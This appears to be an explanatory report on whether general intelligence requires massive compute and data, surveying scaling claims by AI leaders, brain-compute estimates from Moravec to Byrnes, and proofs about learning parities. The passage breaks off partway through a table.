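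Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations*, a blog post from February 2025, that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He said these resources are chiefly data and the compute for training and running the model. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Amodei reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where results on maths contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time.

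If Altman's formula held for every possible system, it would amount to the any-method claim, because a given level of intelligence would always cost the same resources. But another of his three observations is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. Cheaper chips can't explain most of that, since Moore's law, by his own comparison, gives only a doubling every 18 months. A formula that allows for both observations would be

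intelligence ≈ log(resources) + b

where b rises as methods improve. Altman's sentence describes what a developer gets by spending more at a given moment, and he doesn't say how high b could go.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has made the clearest claim that large models are necessary. He told the tech publication Big Technology that he was sure the final AGI systems will need large foundation models as their "key component". A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. He considers it an open question whether this will be the only component, and if pressed he would guess that AGI will also take one or two more big innovations. His view is close to the weak hypothesis that Gwern had attributed to his company.

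In context, Hassabis's "need" is best read as a confident forecast about the systems people will build. He was disagreeing with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who, as Hassabis put it, considers such models a dead end. Hassabis argued that developers will build on them and won't have to throw them away. He didn't say what size counts as large, and he gave no reason to think that a compact alternative can't exist.

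Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has changed his position the most. Gwern quotes him saying of neural networks in 2019, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel from November 2025, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers". He didn't believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything, mainly because today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

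Some readers took this to mean that scaling had stopped working. According to The Decoder (2025), he then clarified that scaling will keep producing improvements and progress won't stall, but that "something important" will still be missing. On his view, today's recipe isn't enough to produce the system he wants, one that can learn any job the way a person does.

He also doubts that progress requires the largest computers. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But he thinks that more compute does help to build the best possible system, especially when everybody is using the same approach. The chip counts show that researchers can demonstrate a good idea on small hardware, but they leave open whether general intelligence would fit on it, since neither system was close to being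 generally intelligent.

### An objection and a reply to something else

In the February 2026 interview, Patel raised an objection with Amodei that he hesitantly attributed to Sutton. On this view, a system with the core algorithm of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and compute, plus specially built practice environments, to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Since today's models do need all that, the argument goes, they must lack the algorithm, and the companies are scaling the wrong thing.

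Amodei granted that there is "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He recalled that OpenAI's early models generalised poorly when they trained on a narrow collection such as fan fiction, and began to generalise when GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as its tasks become more varied, so he sees the practice environments as a way to produce general ability, without having to cover every skill.

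Models train on far more text than a person ever encounters. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years, while the main training phase of MAI-Thinking-1 used 30 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. Amodei suggested that the comparison is unfair because a model starts from random numbers and a brain doesn't. Training might then correspond to something between evolution and a person's own learning.

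Patel's objection has two steps. First, people have a far more efficient learning algorithm, which contradicts the claim that any method needs enormous scale, at least for data. Second, companies are therefore scaling the wrong thing. Amodei disputes only the second step, arguing that today's method will reach general intelligence anyway. He can accept that a better algorithm exists because his hypothesis is that scale is sufficient. Patel's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise, since an inefficient method can still succeed. But the puzzle of how people learn so efficiently matters a great deal to whether general intelligence could be built with far fewer resources, and Amodei's guess that the puzzle doesn't matter leaves that question unanswered.

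Amodei's comparison with evolution does bear on the first step, because if people learn quickly thanks to work evolution has already done, they aren't examples of a learner that starts with nothing. Sutskever had answered this argument three months earlier. He accepts it for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. People's ability to learn these suggests to him that they "might have just better machine learning, period", and he calls their existence a proof that it can be done.

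He added the caveat that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which limits the proof. The example of people shows most directly that a learner can manage with little data, and a learner can do that by computing more, as AIXI does without limit. The difference in data, which Patel and Amodei agree on, is therefore evidence against the claim that every method needs trillions of tokens, but it is much weaker evidence about whether every method needs 10²⁵ FLOP.

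Sutton's own objection was different. In the introduction to his interview with Sutton, Patel summarises it as the view that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will be enough without a new architecture. Here Sutton does disagree with Amodei, who asserts that scale is sufficient. Amodei answers that models with a million tokens of context learn and adapt very well within that context. Sutton's answer, in the interview with Sequoia Capital, is that this doesn't count because "the weights never change", meaning that the parameters stay fixed once the model is in use.

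### Could any of these claims turn out false?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, also distinguish a weak and a strong scaling hypothesis, but define them very differently from Gwern. The weak version is that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law of its training compute. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They conclude that an experiment could refute only the weak version.

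The weak version makes definite predictions. Early measurements across vision, language and audio gave exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by between 15% and 55%. If the loss stopped falling, the law would be wrong. A pure power law has to fail somewhere, because it predicts that enough compute would bring the loss close to zero, and text contains randomness that no model can predict. Microsoft AI's formula avoids this by including a minimum loss. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find the weak version uninteresting, since people care about loss only for what it might imply about ability.

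They object that unpredictability is part of the strong version. If nobody says which abilities will appear, or at what model size, no result can count against it. Gwern admitted this unpredictability in GPT-3's case, saying he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that its abilities would appear where they did, or who could say what a larger model would learn.

The paper also describes two problems of measurement. First, some apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of score. In one study it cites, a language model's arithmetic seemed to improve suddenly when the researchers counted only completely correct answers, but the jump vanished when they gave credit for partly correct ones. Second, the tests may measure the wrong thing. Psychologists trust an IQ score partly because people's results on different tests correlate. The paper argues that language models' results don't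 correlate in the same way, so a model's score has no clear meaning. It recommends that researchers publish exact predictions in advance and use several kinds of score.

Their verdict that the strong version is unfalsifiable doesn't apply to claims that scale is necessary. One success would prove that scale is sufficient for a method, but no failure could refute that claim, because a defender can always reply that the model should have been larger. A defender who names an amount, as Gwern did with his 2.2 million times, can't make that reply. One compact success would refute the claim that every method needs scale, but decades of failure wouldn't prove it, since the next method might work. Its defenders therefore need a theorem or a physical argument.

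The problems of measurement also apply to claims that scale is necessary. To refute such a claim, a small system has to reach general intelligence, and people who disagree about the test can disagree about whether it has. If a small transformer succeeds with the help of a new trick, a defender of the claim that current methods need scale can also say that it no longer counts as a current method, unless they fixed the boundary beforehand. A deadline and a budget, as in the sentence about 2035 in the previous section, make the claim possible to confirm as well as refute, because if no compact system has succeeded by 2035, the claim was true.

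The table classifies the claims as their authors stated them. Most of them name no amount.

| Claim | Resource | Set of methods | Sufficient or necessary? | Amount named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern's strong hypothesis, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | parameters, data and training compute | neural networks whose architecture scales | sufficient | about 7×10²⁹ FLOP to match humans at predicting text, a rough extrapolation |
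| Weak hypothesis, as Gwern attributes it to DeepMind | size and cost of each module | brain-like modules, many not yet invented | expected to be large; size alone not sufficient | none |
| Gwern on efficiency | training compute | routes open to researchers | in practice, necessary to build the large system first | none |
| Sutton on general methods | compute | search and learning, against built-in knowledge | neither; a comparison | none |
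| Sutton on the contents of minds | stored information | any mind | necessary | none |
| Amodei's Big Blob of Compute, Patel | compute, data and training time | models with broad data and a scalable objective | sufficient | none |
| Altman's formula, *Three Observations* | training compute, data and running compute | AI models at a given time | neither; a rate of return | none |
| Hassabis, Big Technology | size of the foundation model | AGI systems that people will build | necessary; probably not sufficient | none |
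| Sutskever in 2025, Patel | compute and data | today's training recipe | not sufficient; people show that less data can be enough | 100 times more would not transform everything |
| Weak version, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | training compute | deep learning | neither; a curve for loss | exponents of −0.07 to −0.35 |
| Strong version, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | training compute | deep learning | sufficient for new abilities | none |

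## The dispute over whether any method would need large scale

Most of the people in the previous section were talking about systems that companies are building. An older debate is about whether a machine of any design could be generally intelligent on modest hardware. The main evidence is the human brain, which is widely accepted to be capable of general intelligence.

An estimate of how much the brain computes gives an upper bound on what a machine needs, at least if the machine works as the brain does. Using it as a lower bound requires showing that the brain is close to optimal, so that no other design could manage on much less. Many people in this debate offer an estimate for the brain, but few argue that it is close to optimal. The estimates are also mostly of the compute and memory needed to run a system, not the compute needed to train it.

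### Moravec's million-fold gap

Hans Moravec was a robotics researcher at Stanford when he wrote *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He argued that AI was making disappointing progress because its computers were about a million times too weak.

Moravec based one of his estimates on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. He took the visual part of the brain to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as finding edges, which implies 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, needed about 160 seconds for each one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this gap by a factor of roughly ten because a clever program could skip some operations. A second estimate, based on how many neurons can change state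 each millisecond, also gave a gap of about a million. He later recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that people found his figure "horribly pessimistic".

Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds prove that flight is possible, but a builder with a weak engine has to get everything else right, whereas "with enough power anything will fly" and the builder can improve the design afterwards. This is a claim about the easiest route, and Moravec did not hold that every method would need large scale. In the same essay, he wrote that there is presumably a way to build something equivalent to a human being but "vastly smaller and more efficient", which evolution has not had the time or space to find. He estimated that the brain is only a hundred-millionth as energy-efficient as physics allows. People still cite the essay in favour of scale. New Savanna (2026), a blog, quotes an AI researcher whose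 carefully designed architectures lost in 2021 to a simple system with far more training compute, and who then found the "Compute Theory of Everything" in Moravec's essay.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought that existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own figures, the brain applies about 1,000 operations to each image and the PDP-10 took 160 seconds for each operation, so the machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if he lacked only speed, he could have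 demonstrated human-level vision on a single photograph.

McCarthy's reply is a good one. A slow computer with enough memory can do whatever a fast one can, given more time, so lack of speed can't be the whole reason nobody had a program that could see. Moravec could answer, as his essay suggests, that researchers find good programs by trying many bad ones, and at two days a trial they can't try many. But then they need the computing power to find the program, and the finished program might need much less. McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase.

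Moravec did have one argument that applies to every algorithm. In *Ripples and Puddles* he granted that existing hardware might seem sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because human eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. A machine that uses all of this data must process each byte, whatever its algorithm. However, this sets only a low minimum for computing power. Ten operations on each of ten million bytes per second is 10⁸ operations a second, about a millionth of what a good gaming graphics card can do.

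### The retina as a yardstick

Two decades later, Moravec made a more careful estimate in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. He predicted that home computers would reach that speed before 2030, and the best gaming graphics cards came close by the start of 2023.

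This method measures a piece of tissue by how much work an efficient program needs to do the same job. It assumes that the retina is typical. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing than the thin retina. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's figure was too small, but a ratio smaller than Moravec's would mean the figure was too large. Sandberg's separate estimate, based on the connections between small columns of cortex, was 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec replied that the retina could mislead in either direction and that counting signals between neurons was the wrong approach, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

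Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a computer running 3×10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess.

McCarthy (2007) drew the opposite lesson from chess machines. He wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that when computers need a lot of computation to do a task as well as people, their designers don't understand how to do it efficiently. He expected human-level chess to eventually take far less computation. He was comparing the machine with the few moves a grandmaster consciously considers, while Moravec was counting all the neurons involved.

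Later chess programs support McCarthy on one measure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, discusses a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes guesses that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, against perhaps a billion synapses, or connections between neurons, in a honey bee. So Deep Blue's 3×10¹² was the cost of one way of playing chess and doesn't tell us the least that chess requires. (A parameter count leaves out the cost of training the network and of searching through moves.)

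The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in the same commentary. Moravec had argued that AI stood still from 1960 to 1990 because its programs ran on computers that executed about a million instructions per second, and that it revived when the machines improved. Hanson pointed out that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because computing power limited them. Those researchers chose problems they thought were limited by how much the program knew. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computers.

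### Is the brain close to the best possible?

In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is already close to the most efficient design physics allows, so any rival would need about as many resources. Brains would then be "simply what economically efficient intelligence looks like in practice", and machines could match them only once conventional chips have nearly finished improving.

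Cannell's first premise concerns the energy of a single operation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. (An electronvolt is the energy that an electron gains from one volt.) Cannell points out that a switch operating at that energy gives the wrong result about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts it fails 1% of the time, and a reliable switch takes about 1 electronvolt. He treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two numbers using a flow of charged particles, which takes about 100,000 particles for 8-bit precision. On these assumptions, the brain's synapses can't run on much less than 0.1 to 1 watt, and the actual brain uses about 10 watts.

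*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes both steps. However reliable a computer is, it needs to lose only the Landauer amount per erased bit, because in principle it can recover the rest of the energy that represented the bit. That removes a factor of about 50. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with a stream of noisy particles. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's estimate.

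Cannell's second premise is about wiring. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* lists the steps of the argument, including the idea that a wire is a row of tiny computers that each copy a bit to the next. Every copy uses energy, so the energy needed grows with the length of the wire, and Cannell arrives at another 0.1 to 1 watt for the brain. The reply on the forum is that moving a bit isn't erasing it. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had considered signals that lose almost no energy, but he thinks light is too bulky for the short connections inside a chip and superconductors are impractical. These are engineering judgements that a new invention could overturn.

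Two physicists interviewed by the foundation Open Philanthropy also doubted that the brain is near the limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre, and he expected this to be very far from the theoretical limits. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit.

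Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should always say so. This makes his conclusion a claim about foreseeable engineering rather than a law of physics.

The third premise concerns circuit depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, so anything a person recognises in a tenth of a second takes at most about 100 steps. Cannell sees this slowness as a sensible use of a fixed energy budget, because a brain running a million times faster would get hotter than the surface of the sun, while a slow machine can spread its energy over an enormous memory. A commenter on the reply objected that Cannell had shown a near-optimal depth only for human vision and had no comparable argument about general reasoning. Cannell called his case about software "softer and less quantitative"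 and said that his record of successful predictions supported it.

For the any-method claim, the gap about software is a more serious problem than the physics. A machine's energy use is the energy per operation times the number of operations, and the first two premises cover only the energy per operation. Even if the brain's operations used as little energy as physics allows, a different algorithm might need a thousand times fewer of them. When a person adds two numbers, billions of signals pass between neurons, while a pocket calculator uses a few thousand transistors. So the argument might set a minimum wattage for a machine that works the way the brain does, but it sets no minimum for r(m) in FLOP.

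Landauer's limit implies that a 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't be doing much more than 10²² FLOP per second. Wolpert expected the true figure to be much lower. This is another upper bound, and it is far too high to settle the dispute.

### Does intelligence depend on living tissue?

Chirimuuta (2026), a philosopher of neuroscience, reaches a similar conclusion in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* without claiming that the brain is optimal. She asks whether anyone could feasibly reproduce what a brain does in a very different material. That would take a formal description of the brain simple enough to run on the other material and rich enough to account for everything the brain is known to do. She argues that there is probably no such description.

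Chirimuuta argues that neurons take a lot of resources to build and run, so brains evolved to get as much signalling as possible out of them. A system gets more out of its material when it uses more of the material's own properties. For example, an arm that signals only "up" or "down" carries one bit, but an arm that can point at any angle carries many more, and the code is then harder to transfer to an object that isn't an arm. A digital computer instead ignores most of its physical properties and uses energy, on cooling for instance, to stop them from interfering. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain must use chemistry as well as electrical signals. Simulating that chemistry digitally takes so much computation that she thinks human-like general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible.

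The brain's efficiency may not show that matching its abilities would take a lot of computation, because copying a mechanism can take far more computation than doing the same job another way. Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his program keep up on a 3,000-megahertz computer, but programs that reproduced it well enough for people to play the games ran on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. Chirimuuta says it is an open question in neuroscience whether the brain's chemistry is essential to what the brain does or a detail that a model could leave out. She cites a highly simplified model of part of the cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

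Her conclusion is also narrower than the claim that any method would need large scale. By "human-like" she means a machine that has the whole range of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, because it approximates the brain's own processes. She allows that artificial neural networks may have, or come to have, an "alien" kind of intelligence. Such a network could meet this report's definition of general intelligence, which doesn't mention consciousness. She doesn't estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the chemistry, and suggests that others should.

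### Computers that were fast enough

On the other side, McCarthy made one of the boldest claims, writing in 2007 that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them. He presented this as his own opinion and gave no calculation. Thirty years earlier, his laboratory's best computer did about 1.5 million instructions per second, about one seventy-millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

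Byrnes quotes two similar claims by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got general intelligence running on "a home computer from 1995", but he thought getting close to this might take a hundred years, or a thousand. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

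There are two objections to the 286. First, a machine must do at least a few operations on every point of every video frame to see, and even that is more than the chip could manage. This seems right for a machine with human eyesight, but blind people are generally intelligent, so the objection counts more against a human-equivalent robot than against general intelligence. Second, the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and no algorithm can fit more information than that into it. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out missing knowledge whenever it needs it. Home computers in 1995 typically had no more working memory than that, although their hard disks held more.

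The memory objection is stronger because it applies to every algorithm, but it depends on an unproven guess about how much a generally intelligent system has to know.

### One gaming card

Byrnes makes a more modest claim and explains his reasoning. He gives 75% odds that one computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top gaming graphics card in January 2023, is enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, which is a higher bar than this report uses. His estimate is for running the system, and it assumes people have had about three years to make it efficient after learning how to build one.

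He starts with an estimate of the brain's computing by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and adjusts it downwards:

1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals in total. Byrnes thinks the evidence favours 10¹³ to 10¹⁴.
2. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Byrnes takes 1, partly because one model of what these signals do in the cortex amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs.
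3. Programmers who understood the brain's algorithms could write them directly for a chip without imitating neurons. Byrnes guesses that this saves a factor of about 100, and admits that he gives no justification.

He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is a very conservative upper bound, and the card can do 8.3×10¹³. Moravec had reached the same number from the retina, but the agreement is not strong evidence because both men had to guess how to convert nerve tissue into computing power. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match*, Carlsmith warns that all such estimates are fragile because we know so little about how brains process information.

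The card also needs enough memory. Byrnes guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge that language models have, such as vocabulary and facts. He thinks GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes and holds about 100 times as much of this knowledge as any person. By these estimates, a person stores about 1 gigabyte of it, and the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes, or 100 billion bits. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would collect about the same amount. The card has 24 gigabytes of memory and could read 10 gigabytes about 100 times a second.

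Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the computing power that human-parity AI would need five years after its first demonstration, about 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. He speculates that they expected no important algorithmic improvements, in which case their estimate is a forecast about current methods. The Metaculus question also set a lower standard, which he thinks a huge language model might meet by brute force.

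In June 2024, Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100, which no longer fits in the card's memory. A reader had reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who supposedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his 75% estimate because he had already allowed for some error. He also argued in his original post that people use only a small part of what they know at any moment, so a machine might keep most of its knowledge in slower storage.

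The other correction was that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs to learn. He now thinks a learner may have to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be right. After training, developers can discard these and compress the rest into a much smaller model. This is close to Gwern's explanation of why large networks train better.

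#### Cannell's objection about memory

In the comments, Cannell argued that the card can't do what Byrnes claims. A graphics chip reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP per second only when it multiplies dense tables of numbers, but the brain's connections are sparse, so most entries in such a table would be zero. He estimated that imitating the brain on this hardware takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The chip would also have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes of connection data from memory every second, but the card can fetch only 10¹². He said that storing the data more compactly would solve the memory problem but require more computing.

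Byrnes replied that if the brain used its huge memory to reduce computation, it would do more thinking per operation than a compact model does. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3×10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it, and that the brain's language areas use ten times as much in the third of a second that a thought takes. Cannell considered the two amounts roughly equal, given the uncertainty. He thought the brain's size instead lets it learn from perhaps a hundredth of the data.

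Newer models give some support to both sides. MAI-Thinking-1 is far more capable than GPT-3 and uses about a fifth as many operations per token, so the amount of computing needed for a given level of capability was not fixed. But it does this by storing more than five times as many parameters and using only a few of them at a time, which is the trade of memory for computing that Cannell described.

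The table compares the estimates of what it takes to match a brain.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | efficient programs that match the retina, scaled up by volume |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10¹⁶ | signals between columns of cortex |
| Byrnes, 2023 | at most 10¹⁴ | signals through synapses, one FLOP each |
| Cannell, in reply to Byrnes | 10¹⁷ | imitation of sparse connections on a graphics chip |

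#### Training and a simple core

Comparison with the brain also suggests that training needs relatively little computing. Byrnes notes that raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 20 years is about 6×10²² FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimate for training Grok 4. He cites AI strategist Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training an AI system might take several hundred million times as much computing as using it for a year. Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference.

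If 6×10²² FLOP is enough to train a person, the claim that every method needs at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train is false, unless evolution's work also counts as training. Byrnes thinks a small team could, with some trial and error, reproduce what evolution built in. Moravec noted that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. But the genome still holds several hundred megabytes, enough for a design that a small team might never find.

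In June 2025, Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*, a post about a simple core of intelligence that today's models lack. If there is such a core, today's models need their size partly to make up for its absence. Human learning is evidence that a more data-efficient way to learn exists, but not that it is simple. Byrnes thinks that if his 2023 estimate is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some important principle that the brain uses, make up for it by brute force, and still not have found it several years later.

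### What would change each side's mind

Cannell already accepts that exotic hardware could be more efficient than a brain, so new chips alone wouldn't refute him. But a program that did the work of several well-understood brain areas with a hundredth of their operations, and did the same for reasoning, would refute most of his argument that any rival to the brain needs about as much computation. Conversely, a general argument that no algorithm can reason with far fewer operations than people use would supply the step his argument is missing.

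An affordable digital machine with all of a person's known capacities would be decisive evidence against Chirimuuta's case. Experiments could also weaken her case by showing that models without chemistry reproduce the speed of animal learning, which she says current models do not. A calculation showing that simulating even one small neural circuit takes an impossible amount of computing would strengthen it.

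Byrnes would have to give up his estimate if human memory turned out to hold tens of terabytes that a machine can't compress, or if a human-level algorithm had been public for several years and still needed thousands of graphics cards. Neither side can run the second test yet, because it requires a human-level algorithm.

McCarthy and Yudkowsky set no deadline shorter than a century, so decades of failure would hardly count against them. Refuting them would require a proof that the tasks a capable human can do need more memory or more operations than an old computer can provide.

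## Learning parities, a task where both claims can be checked by proof

General intelligence has no agreed formal definition, so nobody can prove how much of any resource it needs. Parity learning is a far smaller problem with a formal definition. Computer scientists have proved how much certain methods, including common forms of gradient descent, need to solve it, and they have also proved limits that apply to every possible algorithm.

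The learner has to find a hidden subset of n positions from examples. Each example is a random string of n bits, labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in the hidden positions and 0 if it has an even number.

### A small case by hand

Suppose that n is 4 and the learner has seen four examples.

| String | Label |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 |
| 0110 | 1 |
| 1011 | 1 |
| 1111 | 0 |

The learner can add two strings position by position, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and add their labels in the same way. The result is always another correct example, because two odd counts make an even one, and an odd and an even count make an odd one.

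Adding the third and fourth examples gives the string 0100 with label 1. Its only 1 is in position 2, so position 2 is in the hidden subset. Adding 0100 to the first example gives 1000 with label 0, so position 1 is not in the subset. Adding it to the second rules out position 3 in the same way. The third string has 1s in positions 1, 3 and 4 and has label 1, so position 4 must be in the subset, and the full subset is positions 2 and 4.

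Gaussian elimination does this systematically. For each position in turn, it finds an example with a one there and adds it to every other example that has a one there. With n = 100 it needs about 100 examples, because a random string is rarely a sum of earlier ones. Storing them takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. For each of the 100 positions, it adds a 100-bit string to up to 100 others. That takes up to about a million steps, which a phone can do in about a thousandth of a second.

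A learner that tried the subsets one at a time might have to check all 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 1.3×10³⁰. Even at one operation per subset, that would take about 2,500 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Elimination also uses close to the least data any method could. Each label is one bit and can rule out, on average, at most half of the remaining subsets, so identifying one of 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 labels.

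### Why averages reveal so little

Instead of adding examples together in this way, ordinary gradient descent works out how every parameter should change for each example in a batch, then averages the changes. In 1993 the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a model of learners that receive only averages, called statistical-query learners. Such a learner picks a quantity that depends on one example, such as whether the label equals the third bit, and receives the average of that quantity over all possible examples, with an error of up to some tolerance τ.

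For parities, these averages contain almost no information. If the hidden subset is positions 2 and 4, as in the example above, and the learner guesses position 2 alone, the guess gives the right label for exactly 8 of the 16 possible strings, as a coin toss would on average. Every wrong guess gives the right label for exactly half the strings, because it differs from the hidden subset in at least one position, and flipping the bit there changes one label but not the other. The strings therefore form pairs, and the guess is right for exactly one string in each pair. A guess that has 49 of 50 hidden positions right scores no better than one that has none right, so the learner can't tell when it is getting close.

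A cleverer choice of query doesn't help much, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If a query's values lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1. So at most 1/τ² of the parities can have a correlation of τ or more with it. For every other parity, the oracle that answers the queries can return the same value as it would for random labels. If T is the number of queries, then

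T/τ² ≥ roughly the number of possible subsets.

With a tolerance of 0.01, a query tests at most 10,000 subsets, so a learner with n = 100 needs about 10²⁶ queries. Asking for more precise averages reduces the number of queries, but each query then needs more examples. An average over m examples is typically off by about 1/√m, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. A learner that draws fresh examples for each query therefore needs about one example for each subset it tests, which is little better than trying the subsets one by one.

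In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers to determine whether the number of black squares in an image of a 13 × 13 grid was odd. Each square was black with probability one half. After training on 1,000 images, the network labelled those images correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Elimination would have needed about 170 such images to find the rule exactly.

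Strictly speaking, the statistical-query bound doesn't explain this result. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out two weaknesses in it. First, the bound lets an adversary choose the errors in the answers, while real gradient descent has ordinary random errors. Second, the bound only shows that every learner fails on some parity, so it doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds on one particular parity, such as the one in the grid experiment, the parity of all the bits.

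They proved a result without either weakness. Their network has one hidden layer and normally distributed starting values, and training adds a little random noise at each step. Such a network can represent the parity exactly if it has one more hidden unit than the subset has positions. But for nearly all random settings of the parameters, the gradient is exponentially small in the size of the subset, so the noise outweighs it and the parameters move at random. Unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large, training ends with almost no progress. The theorem applies only to large problems. With a million steps and random values of typical size one, its conditions require a subset of more than 2,000 positions, so it does not cover n = 100.

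The starting weights also matter. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar network can efficiently learn the parity of all the bits if each starting weight in its hidden layer is randomly +1 or −1. If the weights come from a normal distribution instead, training takes exponential time. The +1 and −1 weights also work for a parity that leaves out a few bits, but not for the parity of an arbitrary half of the bits.

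### Small hidden subsets

Gradient descent does much better when the hidden subset is small. If the subset has k positions and the learner knows k, the number of possible subsets, which sets the statistical-query bound, grows roughly as n to the power of k. The table illustrates this for strings of 100 bits.

| Size of the subset | Possible subsets | Labels any method needs, at least | Steps for elimination |
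|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 | about 10⁶ |
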